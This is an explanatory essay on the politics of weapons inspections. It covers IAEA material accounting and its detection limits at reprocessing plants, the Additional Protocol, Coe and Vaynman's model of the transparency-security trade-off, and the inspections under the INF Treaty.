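# The politics of weapons inspections: how WMD verification regimes are built and contested, and what carries over to AI

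## What inspectors do and who employs them

Weapons inspectors check whether a state has given up, or is not building, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, known together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). They visit sites, weigh and count material, take samples, read operating records, and install seals and cameras that keep working after they leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that deals with nuclear material, carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Chemical weapons inspectors followed in 1997. The treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975 but has never had inspectors.

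People use the word "inspection" for three different jobs. *Monitoring* is collecting information about a state's activities through inspectors, instruments, satellites or reports. *Verification* is judging from that information whether the state is keeping a particular commitment. The third job is deciding what to do about that judgement, which falls to a government or a committee of governments.

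Suppose a camera in a store for spent reactor fuel films a cask leaving on a night when the operator's log shows no shipment. The filming is monitoring. Verification is the inspector's work of comparing the film with the log, questioning the operator, recounting the fuel, and concluding whether a clerk forgot an entry or a cask is missing. If a cask is missing, it is a political decision whether to respond with a quiet warning, sanctions or nothing.

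Governments also have a say in the verdict. Sloane and Anderson (2018), two researchers at the US National Defense University, write in a review of the book *The Politics of Weapons Inspections* that the experts report to a political authority. That authority decides whether the state has complied and, if it has not, whether the cause was honest error, negligence or intent. So inspectors can do their work well without changing anything, and governments can reach a verdict that the inspectors' evidence does not support.

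Inspectors usually start from a *declaration*, the state's own account of its materials, sites and activities. They check it for *correctness* (whether what the state declared is true) and *completeness* (whether it declared everything it should have). If a state declares three tonnes of uranium at two plants, inspectors can measure whether the three tonnes are there, within some margin of error. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors would have to show that there is nothing undeclared anywhere in the country. Even an exact count of the declared uranium would reveal a hidden third plant only if the declared figures were inconsistent in a way that pointed to it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) says that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency aims for "credible assurances" that states are keeping their obligations.

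### Three kinds of employer

Inspectors work for a rival state, a standing international agency, or a body the United Nations sets up to deal with one country.

| Employer | Example | Legal basis | Who receives the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other party to a treaty | American and Soviet inspectors at missile sites, from 1988 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 | The government that sent the inspectors; it can take a complaint to a joint commission |
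| A standing agency for nuclear material | IAEA | Its Statute of 1956, plus a safeguards agreement with each state | The Director General, then a Board of Governors drawn from 35 member states, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council |
| A standing agency for chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | The Director-General, then an Executive Council of 41 member states |
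| A body for one country | UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), Iraq, 1991–1999 | Security Council Resolution 687 | The Security Council |

When states inspect each other, the inspectors' government can compare their reports with what it learns from its *national technical means* (its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence), and it doesn't have to convince anyone else of its conclusions. The drawback is that the host is admitting employees of its adversary and has good reason to wonder what else they are looking at.

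A standing agency sends international civil servants instead. States admit them more readily, and third countries are more likely to believe them, but the arrangement also makes them dependent on the states they inspect. The IAEA's Director General appoints an inspector and the Board approves the appointment, but the country to be inspected must then agree to that person. The standard agreement also limits routine inspections. At a reactor, according to the IAEA, the limit is 50 person-days a year.

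An inspection body set up for one country can have far wider powers, because the Security Council can impose them on a government that would never have agreed to them. The body then depends on the Council's willingness to back it.

The two standing agencies differ in who can request an unusual inspection. The IAEA's own staff can request a *special inspection*, which goes beyond the routine ones, when they find the state's information inadequate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only another member state can request a *challenge inspection*, which takes place at short notice, and the Executive Council can stop it with a three-quarters majority.

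*Safeguards* are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, and they cover much more in some countries than in others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, under what is called a comprehensive agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular facilities and items. The treaty requires no safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). These states volunteer a list of civilian facilities, and the agency picks some to inspect.

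The scope of the IAEA's findings depends on its agreement with each state. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency concluded only that the items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use that year. This conclusion did not cover anything those countries keep outside safeguards.

### Counting plutonium

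Nuclear inspection relies on keeping account of nuclear material, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and both can be weighed. Inspectors who know where all of this material is have most of the evidence they need to conclude that there is no bomb.

The IAEA's unit of concern is the *significant quantity*, the amount of material from which one nuclear weapon might be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for processing losses. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, and plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months.

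For accounting purposes the operator divides a plant into areas and, usually once a year, stops to take stock. The balance for each area is the one a shopkeeper would draw up:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Say a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg. According to the plant's records, 450 kg should remain. The operator cleans out the vessels, measures what is there, and finds 430 kg. The material unaccounted for is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

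An ordinary power reactor's fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so the gap should be zero, and any other figure would be alarming. Some gap is expected at a reprocessing plant, which chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. The material moves through the building as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement carries an error. The IAEA gives 1 percent as the expected uncertainty in closing the balance at such a plant.

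The standard deviation of the annual balance is 1 percent of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg, which equals ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as the missing 20 kg in about four years out of ten. An operator who had stolen 20 kg could expect the accounts to look much the same.

A loss would have to reach about 263 kg, enough for some thirty bombs, before the accounts reliably showed it. If the alarm is set so that an honest plant would trip it only 5 percent of the time, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations of 80 kg each, or about 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which brings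 the total to 3.29 × 80 kg, or 263 kg.

The MIT physicist Marvin Miller did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho and got 246 kg for a slightly smaller throughput. Lyman (2005) took up Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found the agency no closer to its goal of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month.

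Measuring more accurately and taking stock more often would both help somewhat. The IAEA's 1 percent figure is based on operating experience from the 1970s, and a modern plant may well be more accurate. But even at 0.2 percent, the agency's figure for uranium enrichment plants, the standard deviation on 8,000 kg would be 16 kg, which is still two significant quantities. With a monthly balance, the throughput is about 667 kg, the standard deviation falls to under 7 kg (leaving aside errors in measuring the stock itself), and the loss that an inspector could reliably detect drops to about 22 kg. That is a big improvement against someone who takes the material all at once. Someone who removes a kilogram or so a month is much harder to detect, especially if an instrument reads slightly wrong in the same direction every time, so that the errors add up over the year instead of cancelling.

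These gaps have turned up in practice. In 1994, the accounts at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, were short by about 69 kg. The operator said the missing plutonium was residue inside the equipment and resisted the IAEA's request to cut the equipment open, but gave way after a campaign group made the discrepancy public. According to Lyman, it then spent $100 million clearing out and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg, which may still be more than one significant quantity. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing roughly 190 kg of plutonium for some eight months before anyone noticed. The accountants detected the loss before the safety instruments did, but about seven months too late to meet the one-month goal.

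Nobody has shown that any plutonium left the building in either case. A discrepancy in the records has many possible innocent explanations, and ruling them out can take years.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Accounts alone cannot rule out the loss of one bomb's worth of material, so inspectors also watch the routes by which it could leave. After measuring a container of plutonium, they seal it, and they need not measure it again as long as the seal is intact. The simplest seals join the ends of a wire around the lid and carry unique markings so that nobody can swap in a copy. Others run light through a fibre-optic loop and log every opening. Cameras cover doors, ponds and cranes between visits. These measures are meant to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where verified material is.

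A broken seal or a dead camera proves nothing by itself, since seals break by accident and power cuts happen. The IAEA's rule is that measuring the material again settles any such anomaly. This works well for fuel assemblies, which an inspector can recount. For powders and liquids, it brings back the measurement error that the seal was there to avoid, so inspectors may never fully resolve a gap in the record at a large plant.

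The agency ordinarily gives at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects a plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. A cheat could use that time to borrow material from another plant to cover a shortfall during the visit, or to replace missing fuel with dummy fuel. The agency may therefore carry out some of its routine inspections at random and without notice. It can also inspect several plants at once, so that the same drum cannot be counted at two of them. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator files its data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, so its account is on record before an inspector arrives.

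### What the Additional Protocol adds

All of this concerns plants that the inspectors know about. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors on routine visits may see only the records and agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The discovery in the early 1990s of nuclear work at undeclared sites, above all in Iraq, showed how little these inspections revealed about the rest of a country. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the model *Additional Protocol*, which a state signs on top of its safeguards agreement. It gives the agency more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity.

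A state with the protocol in force must report on the whole industry around its nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, research that does not yet involve nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. A secret programme has to obtain ore, machines and people, and the more of that industry a state has described, the more chances inspectors have to find an invoice or satellite picture that doesn't match its report.

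Under *complementary access*, inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there, and to other locations to settle a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. They must give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They may take environmental samples, usually by wiping a wall or a machine with a clean cotton cloth. A laboratory can find particles of uranium or plutonium on the cloth and work out from them what the operator handled in that room, sometimes long after the equipment has gone.

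The protocol falls well short of a right to go anywhere at any time. The agency must give its reasons in writing, and it may not check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically". Sampling across a wide area needs separate approval from the Board, and a state that cannot provide access to some locations may offer another way of answering the question. The state can also insist on *managed access*, rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The host may, for example, cover a control panel or keep inspectors to a set route. Under the IAEA's text, such arrangements must not stop inspectors from establishing that nothing undeclared is there. The two sides have to argue out on the day how much shrouding is too much.

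Lawyers have long disputed whether the agency needed the protocol to look for hidden material. A comprehensive agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, which on a plain reading includes material the state has not declared. The agency has worked on that reading since the early 1990s, despite occasional objections. On this view, the agency always had a duty to check that declarations were complete, and the protocol supplied the tools. The agency could already request a special inspection, but doing so is close to a public accusation, and the extra access still requires the state's agreement.

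What the IAEA can conclude about a state each year depends on which agreements are in force. If the state has both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Without the protocol, it vouches only for the material that the state declared. A 2023 report by Hiroshima for Peace listed 72 countries with the broader conclusion and 45 with the narrower one, which had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. For another 60, the agency was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Even the broader conclusion means only that the agency looked across the whole country and found no indication of anything hidden, which doesn't prove that nothing is.

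### Busch and Pilat on what inspections can establish

The fullest assessment of how weapons inspections perform is *The Politics of Weapons Inspections* (Busch and Pilat, 2017), by a political scientist and a specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It examines what monitoring and verification have achieved, what limits them, and how governments should design them. It draws mainly on three countries that gave up weapons programmes or were ordered to, each of which, according to the publisher, represents a "core type" of verification problem. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons by itself and invited inspectors in afterwards. The Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq. Libya renounced its programmes in 2003 and let outsiders verify the dismantling of large parts of them. The book then applies the lessons to North Korea, Iran and Syria, and considers what it would take to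 verify the abolition of nuclear weapons everywhere.

Inspections have had mixed results, with firmer findings on nuclear weapons than on chemical and biological ones. Busch and Pilat recount that inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war reported no sign of a nuclear weapons programme but many open questions about chemical and biological weapons. In Libya, inspectors could confirm that the nuclear programme had ended, but a stock of mustard gas remained undeclared until a new government announced it in 2011. K. M. Zaarour, reviewing Busch and Pilat for the library journal *Choice*, credits inspections with capabilities, access and legitimacy, but warns that they "do not always provide assurance of compliance". Part of Busch and Pilat's own criticism is that the IAEA and the OPCW are too cautious. They argue that the agencies are "not sufficiently utilizing all of the tools at their disposal",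 particularly special and challenge inspections.

Sloane and Anderson think this misunderstands who is in charge. Member states wrote the agencies' mandates, fund them and control enforcement, so urging the agencies to be bolder may mean urging them to do more than the members want. They find the same gap in the chapter on Iraq, a case one of them knows from serving on the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. They write that the chapter largely leaves out the conflicting aims of the Security Council's members, and that the inspectors' difficulties are hard to understand without knowing those aims. They view the technical chapters more favorably.

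The objection is fair, though Busch and Pilat themselves acknowledge that verification requirements "will be decided politically". It is stronger against their complaint about the OPCW than against their complaint about the IAEA. The IAEA's staff can request a special inspection without waiting for a government to ask, so it is reasonable to hold the agency answerable for how seldom it does. The OPCW's staff cannot request challenge inspections, so anyone who wants more of them has to take it up with the member states.

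## Why a state may refuse inspections it would pass

A government that turns inspectors away looks guilty, whether it is hiding a banned weapon or something it is entitled to have. An inspector who checks a missile base for chemical warheads will also see how many missiles are there, which of them work and where the guards are, and this information would help anyone planning to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory on this problem.

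Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals spend so much on arms when they could in principle negotiate the same balance of power and keep the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can relieve that fear by allowing inspections, yet states so often refuse. They attribute the refusal to the *transparency-security trade-off*: monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state.

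### Two states and a possible deal

In the model, a state that may arm (the host) has a dispute with a state that watches it (the monitor). In each period, the monitor either offers a settlement or takes some costly action against the host. That action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up by the monitor. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these alike, and this section calls any of them "conflict".

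If the monitor makes an offer, the host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. A host that accepts then chooses whether to spend money on arming. The attempt succeeds with some probability, and success becomes public at once, since a weapon nobody knows about gives the host no bargaining power. A failed attempt stays hidden unless the monitor detects it. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict.

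Without a deal, the host arms and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that it refuses them because anything they learned beyond the arming itself would help the monitor in a fight. The host is not trying to hide the arming, which the monitor already assumes. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of a hidden weapon.

Under a deal, the host stops arming and the monitor offers it better terms than its present strength would earn. If the monitor catches the host cheating, the deal ends. The conditions for such a deal are simplest when the alternative is conflict, as in this table, whose numbers are invented.

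| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Discount factor: the worth today of a gain of 1 next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's arming effort succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of one period's arming effort | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an effort that has failed | 0.2 without inspections |
| M | Value of conflict to the monitor | 5.8 |
| H | Value of conflict to the host | 2.7 |
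| N | Value to the host once it has armed | 7 |
| M′ and H′ | Values of conflict to the monitor and the host when inspectors are in the country | Depend on what inspectors learn |

The disputed good is worth 1 per period, so its total value over all periods is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10. Conflict destroys part of that value. A deal would save this part, called the surplus, S = 1/(1 − δ) − M′ − H′.

The *transparency requirement* is that the host must not find it worthwhile to arm in secret:

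δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − H′) − k

The right-hand side is the net gain the host can expect from trying to arm, which is the chance of success times the benefit of being armed, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the host stands to lose. The host forfeits S, the most the monitor can offer for good behaviour, if the effort succeeds (probability λ) or if it fails and the monitor notices (probability τ(1 − λ)).

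The *security requirement* is that neither side must gain by openly walking out. In a rearranged form of the paper's inequality:

M′ + [λN + (1 − λ)H − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The monitor gets M′ if it ends the deal by starting a conflict, using everything the inspectors have told it. The host gets the expression in brackets if it ends the deal by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. A deal has to give each side at least what it would get by ending the deal, and the two sides have only 1/(1 − δ) to divide. Without inspectors, M′ and H′ are the same as M and H, and only the transparency requirement matters.

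### The invented numbers worked through

Without a deal there is conflict, because the monitor can expect 5.8 from conflict but at most 5.5 from tolerating the host's arming. Conflict leaves the two sides with a combined 8.5 out of a possible 10, so a deal would save 1.5.

Without inspections, the left side of the transparency requirement is 0.27 + 1.08τ and the right side is 0.674, so τ, the probability that the monitor detects a failed effort, must be at least 0.37. The monitor's satellites and spies give it a probability of only 0.2. The host would therefore cheat, and because the monitor knows this, there is no deal.

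Inspectors can raise the figure. If the only militarily useful thing they learned was whether the host was arming, 0.37 would still be enough, and there would be no upper limit on how much they could see. Coe and Vaynman prove that without a trade-off, some level of inspection always supports a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

Now suppose that each unit of added detection shifts 1 unit of conflict value from the host to the monitor, so that raising τ from 0.2 to 0.5 shifts 0.3. The minimum detection needed for a deal rises slightly, to about 0.41, because a host weakened by inspections gets less out of a deal and has more to gain from arming. There is also a maximum, at about 0.95. The host can expect about 3.45 from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which leaves 6.55 for the monitor. Above the maximum, conflict is worth more than 6.55 to the monitor, so the host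 can no longer trust it to keep the bargain. Any level of detection between 0.41 and 0.95 supports a deal.

If the shift is 4 units instead, as it might be if the suspect sites were also the host's command posts, deterring the host from cheating takes detection of at least 0.72, but the host is safe only up to 0.39. No level of openness meets both requirements. At 0.72, conflict would be worth about 7.9 to the monitor, and 7.9 plus the host's 3.45 is more than the 10 available. At 0.39, the host would be safe but would cheat. With these numbers, no level of openness works once the shift reaches about 2.5 units.

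This outcome leaves both sides worse off, even though neither has misjudged anything. The host would have complied with the agreement under the level of inspection the monitor needs if it could have trusted the monitor not to exploit what the inspectors saw.

Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover a state that never wanted the weapon but faces a monitor that doesn't believe it. They assume that the host would arm if left alone, and that both sides know everything about each other except whether the host is currently arming. The security half of their argument still applies to an innocent host, since inspectors' knowledge is as useful against it as against a guilty one. Coe and Vaynman apply that argument to Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but meant to resume them once sanctions ended.

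### Which arms states should be able to limit

If a state can detect cheating well enough with its own satellites and spies, the model predicts an agreement without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If the states need inspectors, the model predicts an open deal, with inspections, when the inspectors would learn little else of use, and no agreement when they would learn too much. The trade-off should also shape what an agreement covers, since negotiators can choose to limit whatever is easiest to check from outside.

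Battleships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because they are enormous and nothing in civilian use looks like them. A ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be easier to verify than a ban on turning them into bombs. The material is made slowly in a few large plants, but bomb assembly is a small job that could be done at any of many military bases, and a government could pass off the tests as ordinary explosives work. A limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden bombs matter much more against a rival that has none.

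The risk of accepting inspections depends on the host country as well as the weapon. A government risks little where private firms own the relevant plants and newspapers already report on the armed forces. It risks much more where the army runs the plants and also protects the ruler. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) separates a technology's *distinguishability* (how easily military use can be told from civilian use) from its *integration* (how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, and so how much an inspection may reveal).

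This trade-off can change. Better satellites can make inspectors unnecessary. An international agency can, in principle, report only whether a state complied and keep everything else confidential, though this helps only if the host believes that no rival's spies have joined the team. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that the trade-off depends on what each government thinks it must keep secret, and that governments change their minds. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that they needed less secrecy than they had long insisted on. Accounting for what governments believe makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because anyone can explain a failed negotiation afterwards by saying that the trade-off must have looked severe. A fair test needs documents that show what officials thought at the time.

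### Navies, armies and air forces between the wars

Coe and Vaynman have such documents for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Another treaty followed in London in 1930, and neither treaty provided for inspectors.

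Officials in the early 1930s thought they could do without naval inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, wrote in 1932 that investigating the number of ships or the size of their guns was unnecessary, "since there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought a small excess unimportant and a large one easy to notice.

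Aircraft and armies were different, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription left a country full of trained men who could be back in uniform within weeks. Intrusive inspection could still be effective. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament on site after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement.

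Britain refused to accept inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The next year, the First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

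There is good evidence that officials turned down inspections for fear of what they would reveal, but it fits the details of the model less well. For example, the naval treaties had some cooperative monitoring, contrary to the claim that they had none. HMSO's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) required each party to tell the others promptly when it laid a replacement ship's keel, and to report the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The London treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended such reports to smaller warships and set a deadline of one month. Coe and Vaynman count reporting as a form of openness, so by their definition these were open deals. The trade-off was very mild because the reports gave away little and spies could check them.

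The British fear also differed from the one in the model, where the host is afraid that the monitor will use what it learns to attack or out-arm it. Britain feared that the French would stop believing its promise, under the Locarno treaty, to defend them against Germany. By being open, Britain would have lost an ally's confidence, which would have harmed its security, but the model has only two states and no allies. The most vivid British statements date from 1932 and 1933, so they are better evidence about the disarmament talks of those years than about the choice made at Washington a decade earlier.

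Another explanation for the same pattern is that states tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the conference records and internal papers. Delegates did discuss the distinction, but each country described the weapons it most relied on as defensive. The states could also have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made a mechanised army easy to spot. This would have avoided the trade-off by sacrificing part of the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman raise this option and concede that the model leaves it out.

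The interwar period, Iraq and the Cold War together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of those arms races, but three sets of cases chosen by the researchers who proposed the theory cannot establish how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Domestic politics

Many earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, put most of the blame on domestic politics, saying that hawks block treaties, ministries quarrel and legislatures refuse to ratify. Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels persist because inspections themselves carry risk. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections carried no risk, a government could settle the disagreement by accepting as many as its most suspicious hawk wanted.

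More inspectors can win over a hawk whose real objection is that the other side might cheat, but not a legislator with a tank factory in the district or a general whose budget depends on the arms race. The model cannot represent such people because it treats each state as one decision-maker with one set of interests.

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) gives domestic politics a larger role than Vaynman's earlier joint work did. It argues that political upheaval in one country makes agreements with its rivals more likely. A state sees no point in negotiating if it is sure its adversary will cheat, and no need for a treaty if it is sure the adversary will show restraint. A new leader or a wave of unrest makes both kinds of state less certain. The distrustful state may then risk an agreement with strict monitoring, and the trusting one may ask for a written agreement with light reporting.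 Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, a broad tally that includes terms imposed on defeated countries.

Vaynman's argument is about how a country's politics looks to its rivals, while the older one was about domestic fights over treaties. But if the chance of a deal can change while the secrets at stake stay the same, as Vaynman's argument implies, the trade-off cannot be the whole explanation.

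### The wish to stay ahead

Governments may also avoid arms control because they want to win the arms race. Coe and Vaynman cite James Cameron's work on how beliefs about nuclear superiority affected American willingness to negotiate, and John D. Maurer's on the American preference for limiting weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. They answer that even a state bent on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If it would win the race, it can ask for a treaty that formalizes its lead and avoid paying for the race. The Washington Naval Treaty did roughly this when it allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States.

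The reply assumes that the two sides agree on who would win. In the worked example, conflict is worth 5.8 to the monitor and 2.7 to the host, and both know it. Suppose the host is more confident and thinks that conflict would bring it 5. Together the two sides then expect 10.8 from conflict, but a treaty has only 10 to divide, so it cannot satisfy both, even if inspectors could see every weapon without learning any secrets. Coe and Vaynman exclude this kind of overconfidence by assuming that both sides know all the values in the model.

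### Doubt about punishment

Inspections don't deter cheating if nothing happens to a state that is caught. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor can punish cheating with conflict or by returning to whatever it would have done without a deal. It does so only when that is in its own interest, so within the model the threat is always credible.

Real governments find it harder to punish cheating, because sanctions need partners and rearming takes money that a legislature may already have spent elsewhere. In the example, if the monitor acts on only half of the cheating it detects, the probability of detection it needs doubles from 0.37 to about 0.75, even when inspections reveal no secrets. If it acts on less than 37 percent, even perfect detection is not enough. So the proof that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal no secrets depends on reliable punishment. Weapons inspectors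 cannot count on that, because they report to committees of governments.

However, unpunished cheating has not always prevented new agreements. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement on long-range nuclear weapons and violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new missile treaty in 1987, before the Soviet government dealt with the violations in 1989. These examples are weaker evidence about violations that would change the balance of power, such as secretly building a first bomb, because the temptation to cheat is much greater in those cases.

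Leaving a treaty is a poor way to punish a violation because it also ends the inspections. Egel and Vaynman favour agreements that include milder responses, such as the joint commissions for compliance disputes that Washington and Moscow have used since 1972, or sanctions that return automatically and end when the violation does. A government is more likely to impose a penalty if it can keep the rest of the agreement, so the other side has more reason to expect one.

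## American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, while the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing. The treaty let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for more than thirty years. The INF Treaty became the model for inspections in later treaties on long-range missiles, the last of which expired in February 2026.

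### From refusal to the INF Treaty

In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, CIA analysts wrote that the more thorough the inspections, the less the Soviet Union could conceal, "but the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". They recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though they saw no other way to confirm Soviet compliance. In a 1959 proposal at the UN, the Soviet Union acknowledged that inspections were necessary but would also reveal information harmful to security. Moscow probably had more to lose, because foreigners could already read a good deal about American forces in the newspapers.

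Satellites offered a way around the problem for some weapons. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but in 1972 the two governments agreed to something similar in SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. A missile silo takes months to dig and cannot be moved, so each side could count the other's from orbit without either having to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

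Satellite monitoring didn't work for the SS-20, the Soviet missile that most worried Western Europe. It was smaller than the missiles in silos, and its mobile launcher could move at night and escape the satellites. Verifying a ban on such missiles required inspectors on the ground.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost free access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet government refused, believing that inspectors would use the access to study weapons the treaty didn't cover. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors ask to enter plants that handled stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

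By the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States had reduced its demand to permanent access at a single production plant. It had also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly change the balance of power.

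These negotiations are some of the best evidence for the transparency-security trade-off, because the two sides were still arguing about inspections after they had settled which missiles to ban. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, described the argument in his memoir as a choice between observing the Soviet Union and protecting American secrets. The failure of the first round is weaker evidence. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control so that Congress will pay for new weapons. He gives this as one reason Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose cutting these missiles to zero. If American officials expected Moscow to reject zero, the talks might have failed under any inspection rules. In the second round, Mikhail Gorbachev's new view of inspections is hard to separate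 from his general wish for better relations with the West.

The two sides had only a small precedent. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states agreed to admit four-person teams to watch large military exercises. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, records five such inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed the two superpowers more than 340 inspections in its first year.

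### Five kinds of inspection

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and to make no more. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

| Inspection | Purpose | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | To check each side's opening declaration | Within 60 days from 1 July 1988, at 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones |
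| Elimination | To confirm that the host had destroyed its missiles | American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination |
| Closeout | To confirm that a site had stopped all work on these missiles | After the host declared that the work had ended |
| Short-notice | To look for banned missiles at declared sites, including closed ones | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
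| Portal monitoring | To watch everything that left one missile plant | Up to 30 resident inspectors, day and night, for up to 13 years |

Many of the American missiles stood in Western Europe, so the governments there also had to consent to Soviet inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet official told reporters in August 1988 that American teams had made 108 inspections in the first six weeks and that Soviet teams had already checked 26 of the 31 American sites. At the first elimination, the Soviet hosts opened both ends of the missile's canister so that the Americans could measure the SS-20 inside. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the American general who ran the inspection agency, describes his team's access as complete.

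On a short-notice inspection, the host had nine hours to get the team to a site after the team named it, and the inspectors could stay for 24 hours. Each side could make 185 of these visits over the 13 years, but only to sites on the declared list. Inspectors could not search undeclared sites for hidden missiles because the two sides had given up "anytime, anywhere" inspections. To find such missiles, each government relied on its satellites and spies. A secret force would have needed crews, spare parts and occasional test flights, and radar could track the flights.

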